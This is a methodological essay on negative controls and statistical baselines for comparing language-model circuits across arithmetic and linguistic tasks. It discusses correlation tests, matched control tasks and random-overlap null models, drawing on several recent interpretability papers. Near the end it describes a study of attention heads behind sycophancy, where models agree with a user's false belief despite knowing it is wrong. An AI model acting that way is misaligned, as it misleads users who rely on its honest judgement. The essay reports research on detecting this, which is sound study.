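The formula assumes that the relationship stays linear, with the same slope and the same scatter around the line. With a true correlation of 0.8 and a spread one tenth as large, the result is 0.08/0.605, or about 0.13. A researcher would probably report this as no correlation, even though the underlying relationship has not changed.

This may have happened with reverse add and copy-first-op. Once the model has learned both tasks at their training lengths, the gap should stay high and roughly constant. It may vary more early in training, when the model can't yet do either task. This is an inference from the reported lack of transfer, and readers can check it against Cai and colleagues' plots of the gap for this pair. If the gap varies about as much for this pair as for the related pairs, the objection fails.

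The control rules out the possibility that training on any two tasks in the addition format eventually closes the gap between them and makes their head use more alike, because the gap between this pair stayed nearly constant. It can't rule out an effect of accuracy on the ablation maps, because that effect also produces a correlation only when the gap changes.

There are two better ways to use the same data. The first is to compare regression slopes, which measure how much head use changes for a given change in the gap. Under the formula's assumptions, restricting the range of the gap doesn't change the slope but makes its estimate less certain. With a tenth of the spread, the margin of error is ten times as wide, which shows how little information the data contain. The second is to ignore the correlation and look directly at the difference in head use. If addition and copying come to use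 the heads as similarly as addition and subtraction do, but without any transfer, then similar head use isn't enough for transfer. If they remain clearly less similar, that supports the claim even if the gap doesn't vary.

The lack of correlation in attention matrices is also weak evidence because that measure tracks the gap in only two of the four related groups, although transfer occurs in all four. If about half of all related pairs show no correlation on this measure, that result is at most twice as likely for unrelated tasks as for related ones. Four groups are too few to estimate the rate accurately, but they do show that this measure can miss a relationship.

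### Testing the difference between two correlations

Even when the range is adequate, a significant correlation in the related pair and a non-significant one in the control pair don't show that the two pairs differ. One result can fall just inside the threshold for significance and the other just outside it, with very little difference between them. Gelman and Stern explained this in 2006, and Nieuwenhuis and colleagues found in 2011 that inferring a difference in this way was a common mistake in neuroscience.

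The claim requires a test of the difference itself. For independent data points, *Assessing time series correlation significance* gives a transformation, due to Fisher, that makes the distribution of a correlation coefficient approximately normal with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. Two correlations from separate sets of data can then be compared with

$$z = \frac{\operatorname{artanh}(r_1)-\operatorname{artanh}(r_2)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1-3}+\frac{1}{n_2-3}}}$$

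Suppose a researcher has 20 independent points for each pair, with $r$ = 0.6 for the related tasks and 0.2 for the control. The first correlation has a p-value of about 0.005 and the second about 0.4, but the difference between them isn't significant at the 5% level. The transformed values are 0.69 and 0.20, and the standard error of their difference is 0.34, which gives $z$ = 1.43 and a p-value of about 0.15. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, the researcher would need about 70 independent points for each pair. With an effective sample size of 2, the standard error can't be calculated, since $n-3$ is negative.

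Showing that the control pair has no correlation requires a different test, because a large p-value only means that the data don't rule out zero. They may not rule out a strong correlation either. With 20 points and $r$ = 0.2, for example, the 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.54.

An equivalence test assumes that the correlation is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. The researcher first decides which correlations would be too small to matter, for example anything between −0.3 and 0.3. She then claims equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside that range, which amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. Even if the measured correlation were exactly zero, 20 data points would give an interval from −0.38 to 0.38, and she would need at least 32 to claim equivalence. She should set the range before seeing the results and make it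 narrow enough to exclude any value she would have counted as support in the related pair. The test doesn't help if the gap hardly varies, because the lack of variation will then keep the correlation near zero, and enough data will confirm equivalence for that reason alone.

### Correlations across models

Comparing fully trained models avoids trends that arise during training, but differences in general ability could then affect both circuit similarity and behaviour. The most detailed example is *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026). The study tested 13 language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in four formats, written either in digits (44 + 22 =) or in English, Spanish or Italian words.

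For each format, they used attribution patching to score the MLP neurons. They compared each problem with a copy that had its plus and minus signs swapped, and measured how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference between its own answers to the two versions. Because this doesn't require a correct answer, they could also apply it to formats in which a model usually fails. They defined a format's circuit as the top 1% of neurons by average score, and used the Jaccard index to measure its overlap with the same model's numeric circuit.

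| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with numeric circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 87.4% | | |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 (p = 0.003) |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 (p = 0.04) |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (p = 0.10) |

All the average overlaps are well above the roughly 0.005 expected for two random sets of this size. Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate, and the correlation was statistically significant in English and Spanish. With only 13 models, though, the estimates are imprecise. By Fisher's formula, the 95% confidence interval for the English correlation runs from about 0.34 to 0.92. The weaker correlation in Italian isn't good evidence of a weaker relationship. Most models get very few Italian problems right, so accuracy has less room to vary, and a rough test of the difference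 between the English and Italian correlations gives a p-value of about 0.3.

Larger and better-trained models may do better on verbal arithmetic and also have more orderly circuits. Suppose general ability correlates at 0.85 with both overlap and English accuracy. Overlap and English accuracy would then correlate at about 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72, even with no direct connection between them. The 0.85 figures are invented, but correlations that high would account for nearly all of the observed 0.75. De Varda and colleagues report no adjustment for model size or numeric accuracy in this analysis. The 13 models also come from only six families, with four from Qwen and three from Llama, and models in a family probably have similar overlap and English accuracy.

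Comparing formats within one model avoids this, since the model's general ability is the same for all three. De Varda and colleagues found that accuracy was highest in English, then Spanish, then Italian, and that overlap followed this order in every model. However, three formats have only six possible orders, so two unrelated rankings would match one time in six. Repeating the result in 13 models adds less evidence than it seems to, because most language models have probably been trained on more English than Spanish or Italian.

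Lower accuracy could also cause lower overlap, rather than the reverse. The circuit for a verbal format is an average over all the problems, including those the model got wrong. If the model uses different units when it fails, a format with more failures will overlap less with the numeric circuit, which is based mostly on correct answers. To test this, researchers could build every circuit from samples with the same proportion of correct answers. De Varda and colleagues did so for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, in their analysis of individual problems, but not for the comparison across models.

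### Correlations across test items

The analysis of individual problems has far more data. For each verbal problem, de Varda and colleagues added up the attribution scores of the units in the numeric circuit to get the problem's loading on that circuit. They checked whether loading was higher for problems that the model solved. In English, the correlation was positive and significant in 12 of 13 models, with a median of 0.38. In Spanish it was significant in 11 models and in Italian in 9, with medians of 0.32 and 0.29.

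Answers to problems with low loading were almost always wrong, while answers to those with high loading were right more often, but not reliably. De Varda and colleagues conclude that their method predicts failure more confidently than success. One would expect this pattern if the numeric circuit were necessary for a correct answer but other steps, such as reading the number words, could also fail.

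Item difficulty is the obvious common cause. The problems have two or three terms of two or three digits each, and half require a carry. But the arithmetic itself can't explain most of Llama-3.1-8B's failures, since the model solves about 97% of the problems in numeric form. Difficulty in reading the number words is a better candidate. If the model misreads "three hundred and seventy-four", the right number never reaches the later layers. The answer will be wrong, and units that normally process that number may contribute less, even if they have no special role in addition.

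De Varda and colleagues compared loading with four other predictors in Llama-3.1-8B to check whether simpler signals would do as well. Two were probes they trained on 2,000 separate numeric problems to predict whether the model would answer correctly. The others were the average log-probability of the model's answer and its answer entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token just before it answers.

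| Format | Variance in correctness explained by circuit loading | Variance explained by answer entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Loading matched or outperformed both probes in every format and remained significant after controlling for all the other predictors, including entropy. Harder problems usually make a model less certain, so this is evidence against difficulty being the whole explanation. But entropy is an imperfect measure of difficulty, so the loading score could still reflect some of difficulty's effect. A more direct check would compare only problems with the same number of terms, digits and carries. Problems could also be matched on the length of their number words.

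De Varda and colleagues name Alan Sun's 2025 paper, *Circuit stability characterizes language model generalization*, as the closest earlier work. By their account, Sun used the stability of a model's circuit across arithmetic subtasks to predict the model's accuracy on them. All the problems were in numeric format, and Sun predicted accuracy on whole subtasks. Difficulty could be a common cause there too, because a harder subtask might both lower accuracy and make the circuit less stable.

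### The missing control

De Varda and colleagues included one negative control, in a separate experiment on all 13 models. They ran each problem with its signs reversed, but gave the numeric circuit its activations from the original problem, and measured how far this restored the model's original preference. The effect was larger for problems that the model solved, with a positive correlation in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format. For the control, they repeated the procedure with the same number of random units in each layer, and the correlations were much smaller.

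A comparison with random units rules out the possibility that any 1% of units in the same layers would predict success equally well. But most units have little effect on any particular answer, so a random set is easy to outperform. The comparison doesn't test for units that matter in nearly every task, like the general-purpose components that Li and Subramani found in all their circuits for one model. Such units would be in the numeric circuit and would also help to predict success on verbal problems.

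In another experiment, they found that the circuit for any format predicted success in every other format, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.53 in Llama-3.1-8B. They take this as a sign that all four formats share an arithmetic circuit, but general-purpose units would produce the same pattern. It is hard to tell the two explanations apart without a control circuit that should fail to predict success.

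The missing test would use the circuit for an unrelated task. A researcher would find the top 1% of units for that task in each model and calculate every arithmetic problem's loading on them. This would take little extra compute, because attribution patching already scores every unit on every problem. If the unrelated circuit predicted English accuracy about as well as the numeric one, the result would no longer support a shared arithmetic mechanism. If it predicted accuracy much less well, general-purpose units would be a less likely explanation. With 2,000 problems per model, even a modest difference should be detectable. Across 13 models, a fall in correlation from 0.75 to 0.2 would have a p-value of about 0.09 if the two correlations were independent. They would come from the same models, so the researcher would need a test for dependent correlations.

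In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) selected eight attention heads using artificial prompts made of repeated symbols, then removed those heads during a task in ordinary language. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. Eight heads selected on an unrelated task would be a stricter comparison than random heads, and would be easy to add to this design.

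The result of an intervention can also be ambiguous without an unrelated task for comparison. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for neurons that Llama models use for arithmetic in symbols, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but not another, they copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one. In Llama-3-8B, this corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, while copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that most failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from the use of a different one.

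This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the neurons and the answer changed. But they copied activations at the final token from layer 16 onwards, and a simple probe could reliably read the answer there from layer 19. So some of the copied activations may have already encoded the answer, in which case the shared neurons could be ones that output numbers in any task. A control could take the activations from a prompt in which the model only has to repeat the same number. If these also corrected most of the failures, the experiment would show that the formats share a way of producing numbers, but not necessarily a way of adding them.

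## How to choose an unrelated pair

The ideal unrelated pair resembles the related pair in everything except that its tasks don't share a computation. This follows a rule that Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen gave epidemiologists in 2010, which says that a negative control should have the same likely sources of bias as the relationship under study and lack only the causal path that the researcher wants to test. In circuit studies, that path is a shared computation, and the sources of bias are anything else that could make two circuits look alike.

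The simplest way to choose an unrelated pair is to keep one task from the related pair and replace the other. If the claim is that addition and subtraction share a mechanism, the control could pair addition with a task that looks as much like subtraction as possible but involves no arithmetic.

### What the replacement has to match

The new task should have the same input format, answer format, vocabulary and length as the task it replaces, and be about as difficult. The model should also have similar accuracy on the two tasks and have had a similar amount of training on each.

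Surface features can change a circuit considerably. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) compared circuits for 32 versions of four tasks. They defined a circuit as the top 5% of edges, so they measured overlap by shared edges instead of shared components. In indirect object identification, they replaced names such as Mary and John with labels such as Person X and Person Y. The circuits for the two versions overlapped by only 0.30 to 0.39, depending on the model.

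Even the position of the relevant words affects circuit overlap. In entity binding, another of their tasks, the model reads a list of objects and the boxes that contain them, then names the object in one of the boxes. With eight boxes, the circuits in Qwen2.5-7B for questions about the fifth and sixth boxes overlapped by 0.76, while those for the first and eighth overlapped by 0.41.

A poorly matched control usually favours the shared-mechanism claim. If subtraction has the same vocabulary as addition and the control task doesn't, the control pair will tend to have lower overlap even if neither pair shares a mechanism. A control that is too similar to the related pair makes the test harder to pass, so when exact matching is impossible, a slightly too similar control is safer. Low accuracy on the control task also tends to favour the claim, because a noisy circuit overlaps less with every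 other circuit.

Matching the answer format includes matching how the model splits answers into tokens. Rai and colleagues studied arithmetic only in Llama-3.1-8B, because the other two models split most two- and three-digit numbers into several tokens, so the first token isn't the full answer. Researchers can easily equalize training exposure when they train a model from scratch, but for a pretrained model they can usually only guess at it.

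### The controls in the length-generalization study

Cai and colleagues used two control pairs, which meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Condition | Reverse add and copy-first-op | String copy and string reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Input format and vocabulary | the same | the same |
| Answer format | digits, but one fewer than in a sum | the same characters in a different order |
| Training exposure | equal | equal |
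| Difficulty | copying is easier | similar, since neither task changes any character |
| Computation | no arithmetic in copying, but both tasks read the digits of the first number | different positions, but possibly the same way of fetching characters |

Copy-first-op is a good control for the effects of format and practice with long inputs, but its weakness is that copying and addition differ in difficulty. A model may learn to copy long before it learns to add, so the two tasks can be at different stages of learning at the same checkpoint.

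Addition and copying both require the model to find the digits of the first number in order. If the same heads do this in both tasks, the control pair will show some similarity unrelated to arithmetic. This makes the test stricter, so it isn't a problem for Cai and colleagues, who found no correlation for the pair.

A more serious problem is that copy-first-op removes both the arithmetic and the need to line up two long numbers, since the model can ignore the second one. Related tasks such as subtraction might therefore help because they give the model practice at lining up digits, whether or not they share any arithmetic with addition. A better control would have the model write the larger digit of each pair, so the answer to 82050465+23782955= would be 83782965. If practice with long examples of this task also helped with addition, lining up the digits would be enough to explain the transfer.

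String copying and string reversal match much more closely on the surface, but it is harder to argue that they involve different computations. In both, the model repeatedly finds one character of the input and outputs it, and only the order differs. This similarity makes the lack of transfer between them more impressive, but it also makes the pair a poor negative control for comparing circuits. The model could easily use the same heads for both tasks, so a similarity between the circuits would be ambiguous.

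### Separating format from computation

One control pair can't show whether a similarity comes from the format or the computation, so researchers need comparisons that vary each separately. The table lists such comparisons for multiple-choice science questions.

| | Same computation | Different computation |
|---|---|---|
| Same format | Two halves of the science questions. Their overlap is the most that one can expect from this method. | Science questions and a task that asks for the longest option, both answered with a letter. Their overlap shows the effect of the format. |
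| Different format | Science questions answered with a letter and the same questions answered with a word. Their overlap shows how far the circuit survives a change of format. | Science questions answered with a letter and sums answered with a number. Their overlap shows the effect of general-purpose components and of the method. |

Suppose a researcher finds an overlap of 0.45 between science questions and questions about the colours of objects, both multiple-choice, and suspects that the model retrieves the answers in the same way. The overlap between science questions and sums that aren't multiple-choice is 0.20, which seems to support her. But if science questions overlap by 0.43 with multiple-choice questions that ask which option is longest, nearly all of the difference comes from the format. If that overlap is only 0.22, the format explains very little of the difference, and a shared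 way of retrieving answers becomes more plausible.

### A study built on matched tasks

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) come close to this design in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* They asked whether language models process language and arithmetic with separate circuits, as the human brain largely seems to. They found circuits for ten tasks in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 pairs of original and corrupted prompts per task.

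Four tasks use the same arithmetic expressions, each with three numbers joined by plus, minus or times signs. In the first, the model calculates the result in digits ("The answer to 2 * 1 + 3 = is"). In the second, it does the same calculation in number words. In the other two, it only converts the expression, from digits into words or from words into digits. The corrupted prompts replace each expression with a different one that has the same number of tokens as the original in all four tasks.

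The fifth task consists of school word problems. In the sixth, the model outputs the part of an expression that has to be calculated first, such as 2 * 5 in 6 + 2 * 5. In the seventh, the language counterpart of the sixth, the model is given a short sentence and outputs the head word of its lowest constituent, such as "students" in "many students study". The last three tasks, from earlier work by Hanna and colleagues, test subject–verb agreement, the choice between "he" and "she", and knowledge of categories (roses are flowers).

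Kisako and colleagues defined each circuit as the top 2.5% of edges. Overlaps were generally low, and the highest were between the two versions of the calculation task and between the two conversion tasks. Calculation and conversion did not overlap notably, although they use the same expressions. The researchers concluded that a circuit depends more on the task than on the notation or the input.

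They also measured cross-task faithfulness, the faithfulness of one task's circuit on another task. In their version, a score of 0 means the result is no better than with the corrupted prompt. Here are the scores on two of the tasks for the two models they discuss most.

| Task the circuit comes from | Calculation in digits, Llama-3.1-8B | Calculation in digits, Qwen3-8B | Digits to words, Llama-3.1-8B | Digits to words, Qwen3-8B |
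|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation in digits | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Calculation in number words | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Word problems | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Digits to words | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Words to digits | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Part to calculate first | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Head word | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
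| "He" or "she" | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Categories | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The circuit for calculating in number words works about as well on digits as the original circuit does, at least in Qwen3-8B. In all five models, it works better on digits than the circuit for converting digits to words, although the conversion task uses the same input expressions as the calculation in digits. The difference is small in Gemma-2-2B, where the scores are 0.26 and 0.25. This comparison supports the conclusion that the circuit depends on more than the input.

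Still, the conversion circuits work surprisingly well on a calculation that conversion doesn't require. Across the five models, they achieve between 56% and 90% of the score of the calculation's own circuit. In the two models in the table, the digits-to-words circuit has about 60% of the number-word circuit's advantage over the average of the last three tasks. The conversion tasks probably share some general handling of numbers with the calculation. Notation doesn't explain the result, because the words-to-digits circuit works about as well as the digits-to-words circuit.

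The conversion tasks are even simpler than they look because Kisako and colleagues score only the first token of the answer. For 2 * 1 + 3, the model only has to produce "two". This is just repeating the first number in a different notation, which is very close to copy-first-op. The results don't carry over directly to Cai and colleagues' small models, but they make it more likely that copying the first number and adding have something in common.

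Kisako and colleagues suggest that converting an expression may instead need far fewer than 2.5% of the edges, so the circuit includes unnecessary edges that happen to help with calculation. They tested this in Qwen3-8B by using the smallest circuit for each task with a faithfulness above 0.85, and the conversion circuits did become less useful for other tasks. But this also shrinks the conversion circuits and enlarges the calculation circuit, which only reaches a faithfulness of 0.60 with 2.5% of the edges. A smaller circuit will usually do worse on other tasks whatever it contains. Cutting the agreement circuit to the same size as the conversion circuits would show how much of the drop comes from size alone.

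The comparison between language and arithmetic is less well controlled than the comparison between notations. The three tasks from Hanna and colleagues differ from calculation in vocabulary, sentence structure and type of answer as well as in computation. The comparison lacks a grammatical task with the same surface features as arithmetic. For example, the model could choose between "is" and "are" after "The box with 12 keys", which contains a number but requires no calculation. If the circuit for this task still had little in common with the one for calculation, the case for separate circuits would be stronger.

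### When the description of a task is misleading

Two tasks that seem unrelated can share a hidden step. The head-word task was meant to test language, but on it the digits-to-words circuit achieves between 43% and 85% of the score of the task's own circuit, depending on the model. The circuits for agreement, pronouns and categories achieve at most 16%. Head words and number conversion would therefore be a poor control pair, even though one involves grammar and the other numbers. Both tasks require the model to pick out an item from an expression in the prompt, which may be the shared step. This can't be the whole explanation, because finding the part to calculate first also requires picking out an item, and the circuit for that task does poorly on head words.

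It's also possible to mistake an unrelated pair for a related one. In all five models, the circuit for working out which part of an expression comes first was no better at calculation than the best of the circuits for agreement, pronouns and categories, even though this step seems essential to calculating the expression. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the models don't parse an expression before calculating it, and may instead rely on memory or a collection of shortcuts.

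The results in the other direction show why unrelated tasks are needed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the calculation circuit scores 0.43 on finding the part to calculate first, compared with 0.51 for that task's own circuit. The circuits for agreement, pronouns and categories score 0.40 or 0.41 on the same task, so the calculation circuit's score is not strong evidence of a shared step. In Qwen3-8B, counting the whole answer instead of only its first token lowered these scores, so part of the apparent sharing may come from the scoring method.

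Researchers are less likely to overlook a step that two tasks share if they list what each task requires, including simple operations such as finding a digit or repeating a word. But a model may not follow the steps a person would. It is safer to use several control tasks that leave out different steps, so that one wrong guess about the model's steps doesn't decide the result.

### When the model can't do the task

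Llama-3.1-8B solves only 11.4% of the word problems in Kisako and colleagues' test, yet its circuit for them has a faithfulness of 0.92. Both can be true because faithfulness depends on how far the model rates the right answer above the answer to the corrupted prompt. A model can rate the right answer above that one and still output something else. The circuit may therefore reflect how the model responds to the numbers in a problem more than how it solves the problem. The circuit's high scores on both calculation and conversion are hard to interpret for the same reason, and Kisako and colleagues acknowledge that low accuracy weakens their conclusions about this task.

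The faithfulness measurement can also be unreliable. In one version of entity binding, Rai and colleagues identified the boxes by colour, and Qwen2.5-7B answered 57% of the questions correctly. The full model scored almost the same as it did with all edges ablated, so the denominator in the faithfulness formula was close to zero. To see how much the score could vary by chance, they repeatedly drew two random samples from the same test set and compared the results. For this version, differences of up to about 122 percentage points were within the normal range, compared with a median of 5.6 points for the other versions. They excluded the comparison that depended on this version.

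The model should reach a minimum accuracy on a control task, and its scores on original and corrupted prompts should differ clearly. Researchers can check both before they extract any circuits. If they check only after seeing the overlaps, they may be stricter with the controls whose results they dislike.

### Controls chosen for their results

A control pair tests a method only if the researcher has a reason, independent of the result, to call the tasks unrelated. If she calls two tasks unrelated because their circuits have low overlap, she can't use that low overlap to show that her method distinguishes related from unrelated tasks. Cai and colleagues avoid this circularity for copy-first-op because the task's description alone shows that it involves no addition.

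Trying several controls and reporting only the most favourable one weakens the evidence from a low-overlap result. Suppose general-purpose components produce high overlap in half of all unrelated pairs. A single control chosen in advance then has a 50% chance of showing low overlap. A researcher who tries five independent controls has a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of finding at least one with low overlap, so readers would learn almost nothing if she reported only that one. If she reports all five, the chance that every one shows low overlap is only about 3%. That chance would be higher if the controls were correlated, as they would be if all five included addition.

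A researcher can also drop an inconvenient control without intending to mislead. After finding that number conversion and head words have similar circuits, she might decide that they were never a proper control because both involve picking an item from the prompt. She may be right, but dropping the pair removes the evidence that this shared step can produce similar circuits. She should report the pair and add a new control that lacks the step.

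Choosing several controls in advance also makes it possible to vary how closely they resemble the related pair. For a claim that addition and subtraction share arithmetic, one could compare addition with these four tasks:

1. subtraction
2. writing the larger digit of each pair
3. copying the first number
4. copying a string of letters of the same length

If addition and subtraction share arithmetic, they should overlap clearly more than addition and the larger-digit task do. A large drop in overlap with addition from the larger-digit task to copying the number would suggest that lining up two numbers matters most. If the overlap drops only when letters replace digits, the circuits probably share components that process digits. If it never drops, it comes from components or features of the method that all the tasks have in common.

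The position of the drop is more informative than the order of the tasks. Surface similarity would also produce the predicted order, because each task in the list looks less like subtraction than the one before. Finding that order by luck is unlikely, since four tasks have 24 possible orders.

### How high the overlap could be

Researchers also need to know how much overlap to expect when two tasks do share a mechanism. The overlap can be far below 1, even for two versions of the same task. Rai and colleagues compared versions that differed in only one respect and found average overlaps from 0.30 to 0.66 across tasks, models and types of change. Their averages for Llama-3.1-8B follow.

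| Task | Difference between versions | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | digits or a question in words | 0.35 |
| Addition | two or three numbers | 0.36 |
| Addition | wording of the question | 0.53 |
| Indirect object identification | names or letters | 0.38 |
| Indirect object identification | number of people, or an extra sentence | 0.50 |
| Indirect object identification | word order, or active and passive | 0.60 |
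| Entity binding | boxes labelled by letter or colour | 0.52 |
| Entity binding | number of boxes | 0.66 |
| Sequence completion | complexity of the repeated pattern | 0.50 |

Part of the shortfall comes from the particular examples used. When Rai and colleagues split the examples for a single version into two separate halves, the resulting circuits overlapped by only 0.58. At the other extreme, two random sets that each contain a share $p$ of all edges have an expected overlap of about

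$$J_{\text{random}} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

which is 0.026 for 5% of the edges. An overlap of 0.35 therefore looks low on a scale from 0 to 1, but it is more than half of the way from the random value to the split-half value.

This leaves little room for a difference between related and unrelated tasks. Rai and colleagues found an overlap of 0.26 between the circuits for addition and entity binding, compared with 0.35 between addition in digits and in words. To put such figures on a common scale, one can calculate

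$$J' = \frac{J-J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{split}}-J_{\text{random}}}$$

where $J_{\text{split}}$ is the overlap between the two halves. This gives 0.42 for addition and entity binding and 0.58 for the two versions of addition. The scale is only approximate, because the split-half overlap varies between tasks. Some pairs of versions even exceed 0.58. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the highest overlap between versions of indirect object identification that differ in word order or voice is 0.86. Researchers should measure the split-half overlap for each of their own tasks, with the same number of examples per circuit as in the main comparison.

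Two circuits with low overlap can still do the same thing. The circuits for addition in digits and in words overlap by only 0.35, yet each works almost perfectly on the other's problems. The circuits for the names and letters versions of indirect object identification overlap slightly more, at 0.38, but each does clearly worse on the other version than that version's own circuit does. Two versions of one task are therefore only a probable positive control. Splitting the same examples into two halves gives a nearly certain one.

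### A procedure for choosing the pairs

1. Name the computation that the two tasks supposedly share, and list the other explanations for a similarity between their circuits.
2. Keep one of the tasks and write down the format, vocabulary, length and steps of the other.
3. Choose at least one control task with the same format and a different computation, and one that differs in both. Add a version of the original task with the same computation in a different format.
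4. Choose further controls that each leave out one more step, as in the example with addition and subtraction.
5. Check the model's accuracy on every task and the difference between its scores on original and corrupted prompts. Replace unsuitable tasks before extracting any circuits.
6. Write down which pairs should have high overlap under each explanation, and how large a difference would count as support for the claim. If two explanations predict the same results for every pair, add a control for which they differ.
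7. Extract all circuits with the same method, size and number of examples. Include two halves of each task as positive controls.
8. Report the results for every pair, including controls that turned out to be more similar than expected.

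## How much the circuits of unrelated tasks overlap

Circuits for unrelated tasks overlap to some extent. Two circuits made of randomly chosen components usually have an expected overlap slightly above zero, and real circuits overlap far more, partly because an attribution method tends to select the same kinds of component for every task. A researcher who finds an overlap of 0.6 between two related tasks therefore needs to know whether unrelated tasks in the same model overlap by 0.05 or 0.6.

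### The overlap of two random circuits

Suppose a model has $N$ components and two circuits each contain $k$ of them, chosen at random. Each component in one circuit has a probability of $k/N$ of also being in the other, so the circuits should share about $k \times k/N$ components. The number in either circuit is $2k$ minus the shared ones, which gives an expected overlap of about

$$J \approx \frac{k^2/N}{2k-k^2/N} = \frac{k}{2N-k}$$

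This is the earlier formula for random sets of edges, written with counts instead of shares. The exact probability that the circuits share $x$ components comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

$$P(X=x)=\frac{\binom{k}{x}\binom{N-k}{k-x}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

In a model with 1,024 attention heads, two circuits of 10 heads each have an expected overlap of about 0.005 by chance. The probability that they share two or more heads by chance is about 0.004, so sharing two heads, an overlap of 2/18 or 0.11, is significant at the 1% level.

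Several studies use this test. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) applies it to sets of 10 heads and shows that the overlap expected by chance falls as models get larger, so even a moderate overlap becomes highly significant. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compares the circuits of models before and after instruction tuning. It reports that 95% of random pairs of 10-head circuits overlap by no more than about 0.05, and that every observed overlap is far higher.

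The test is easy to pass because it only checks whether both circuits could be uniform random draws, which no attribution method produces. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) points out that whether an overlap is significant depends on how one models a random circuit.

### Matching the random circuits to the real ones

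A better null model keeps the features of the real circuits that have nothing to do with the claim, such as how many attention heads and MLP blocks they contain. To calculate the expected number of shared components, divide the model's components into groups. If group $g$ has $n_g$ components, and the two circuits contain $a_g$ and $b_g$ of them, the expected number in common is

$$\sum_g \frac{a_g b_g}{n_g}$$

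Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, shows how much difference this can make. It has 234 components, made up of 208 attention heads and only 26 MLP blocks. Li and Subramani's appendix lists the size of each circuit and the percentage of it that is MLP blocks. For one of their two attribution methods, these figures imply the following counts.

| Task | Components in circuit | MLP blocks | Attention heads |
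|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Boolean logic | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| Indirect object identification | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| Colour questions | 25 | 23 | 2 |
| Science questions, easy | 23 | 22 | 1 |
| Science questions, challenging | 23 | 19 | 4 |

These calculations use Li and Subramani's data but are not theirs. For two circuits of 23 components drawn at random from all 234, the expected overlap is 23/(468 − 23), or about 0.05. If both circuits contain only MLP blocks, there are only 26 components to draw from, and the expected overlap is 23/(52 − 23), or about 0.79. Li and Subramani report overlaps between 0.62 and 1.00 for this model and its instruction-tuned version, a range that is far above 0.05 but includes 0.79.

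Each circuit of this kind leaves out only three of the 26 blocks, so any two must share at least 20, and their overlap is at least 20/26, or 0.77.

The real circuits include a few heads, so the fairest comparison uses the actual counts. The next table makes this comparison for all five models, averaged over the 15 task pairs. The observed averages come from rounded figures in the appendix, so they may be off by a hundredth or two.

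| Model | Components | Chance, all components alike | Chance, matched by type | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 234 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 234 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 700 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 700 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,188 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

The preference for MLP blocks accounts for more than four fifths of the difference between uniform chance and the observed overlap in the Gemma models, and about two fifths in the others. An overlap of 0.4 would be unusually low in Gemma 2 2B but about average in Qwen3-4B. In Gemma, a related pair can't overlap much more than an unrelated pair, because unrelated tasks already come close to the maximum of 1.

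Matching by type doesn't explain all the overlap, even in Gemma. Li and Subramani found identical circuits for Boolean logic and indirect object identification. Both circuits leave out the same five of the 26 MLP blocks, and there are 65,780 ways to choose five, so the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But those five blocks may matter little for most short prompts, so the match doesn't show that the model evaluates "true and (false or true)" in the same way as it works out who received the apple.

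Matching random circuits by layer as well is useful for attention heads but not for MLP blocks. Each layer has exactly one MLP block, so a layer-matched random circuit has the same MLP blocks as the original, and the expected overlap equals the observed one. For attention heads, layer matching can change the baseline considerably. Suppose two circuits each contain 32 of a model's 1,024 heads. If the heads are drawn uniformly at random from the whole model, the circuits share one on average. If both circuits are drawn from the same quarter of the layers, which contains 256 heads, they share four on average.

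*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) examines the attention heads involved in sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and in judging a statement to be false. It ranks heads by how much their output differs between two conditions, then compares the top heads for each task, choosing how many to include so that two tasks would share about one by chance. Tasks that involve judging correctness share 12 to 25 times as many heads as chance predicts. Unrelated tasks about sentiment and topic, used as negative controls, still share four to seven times as many as chance predicts.

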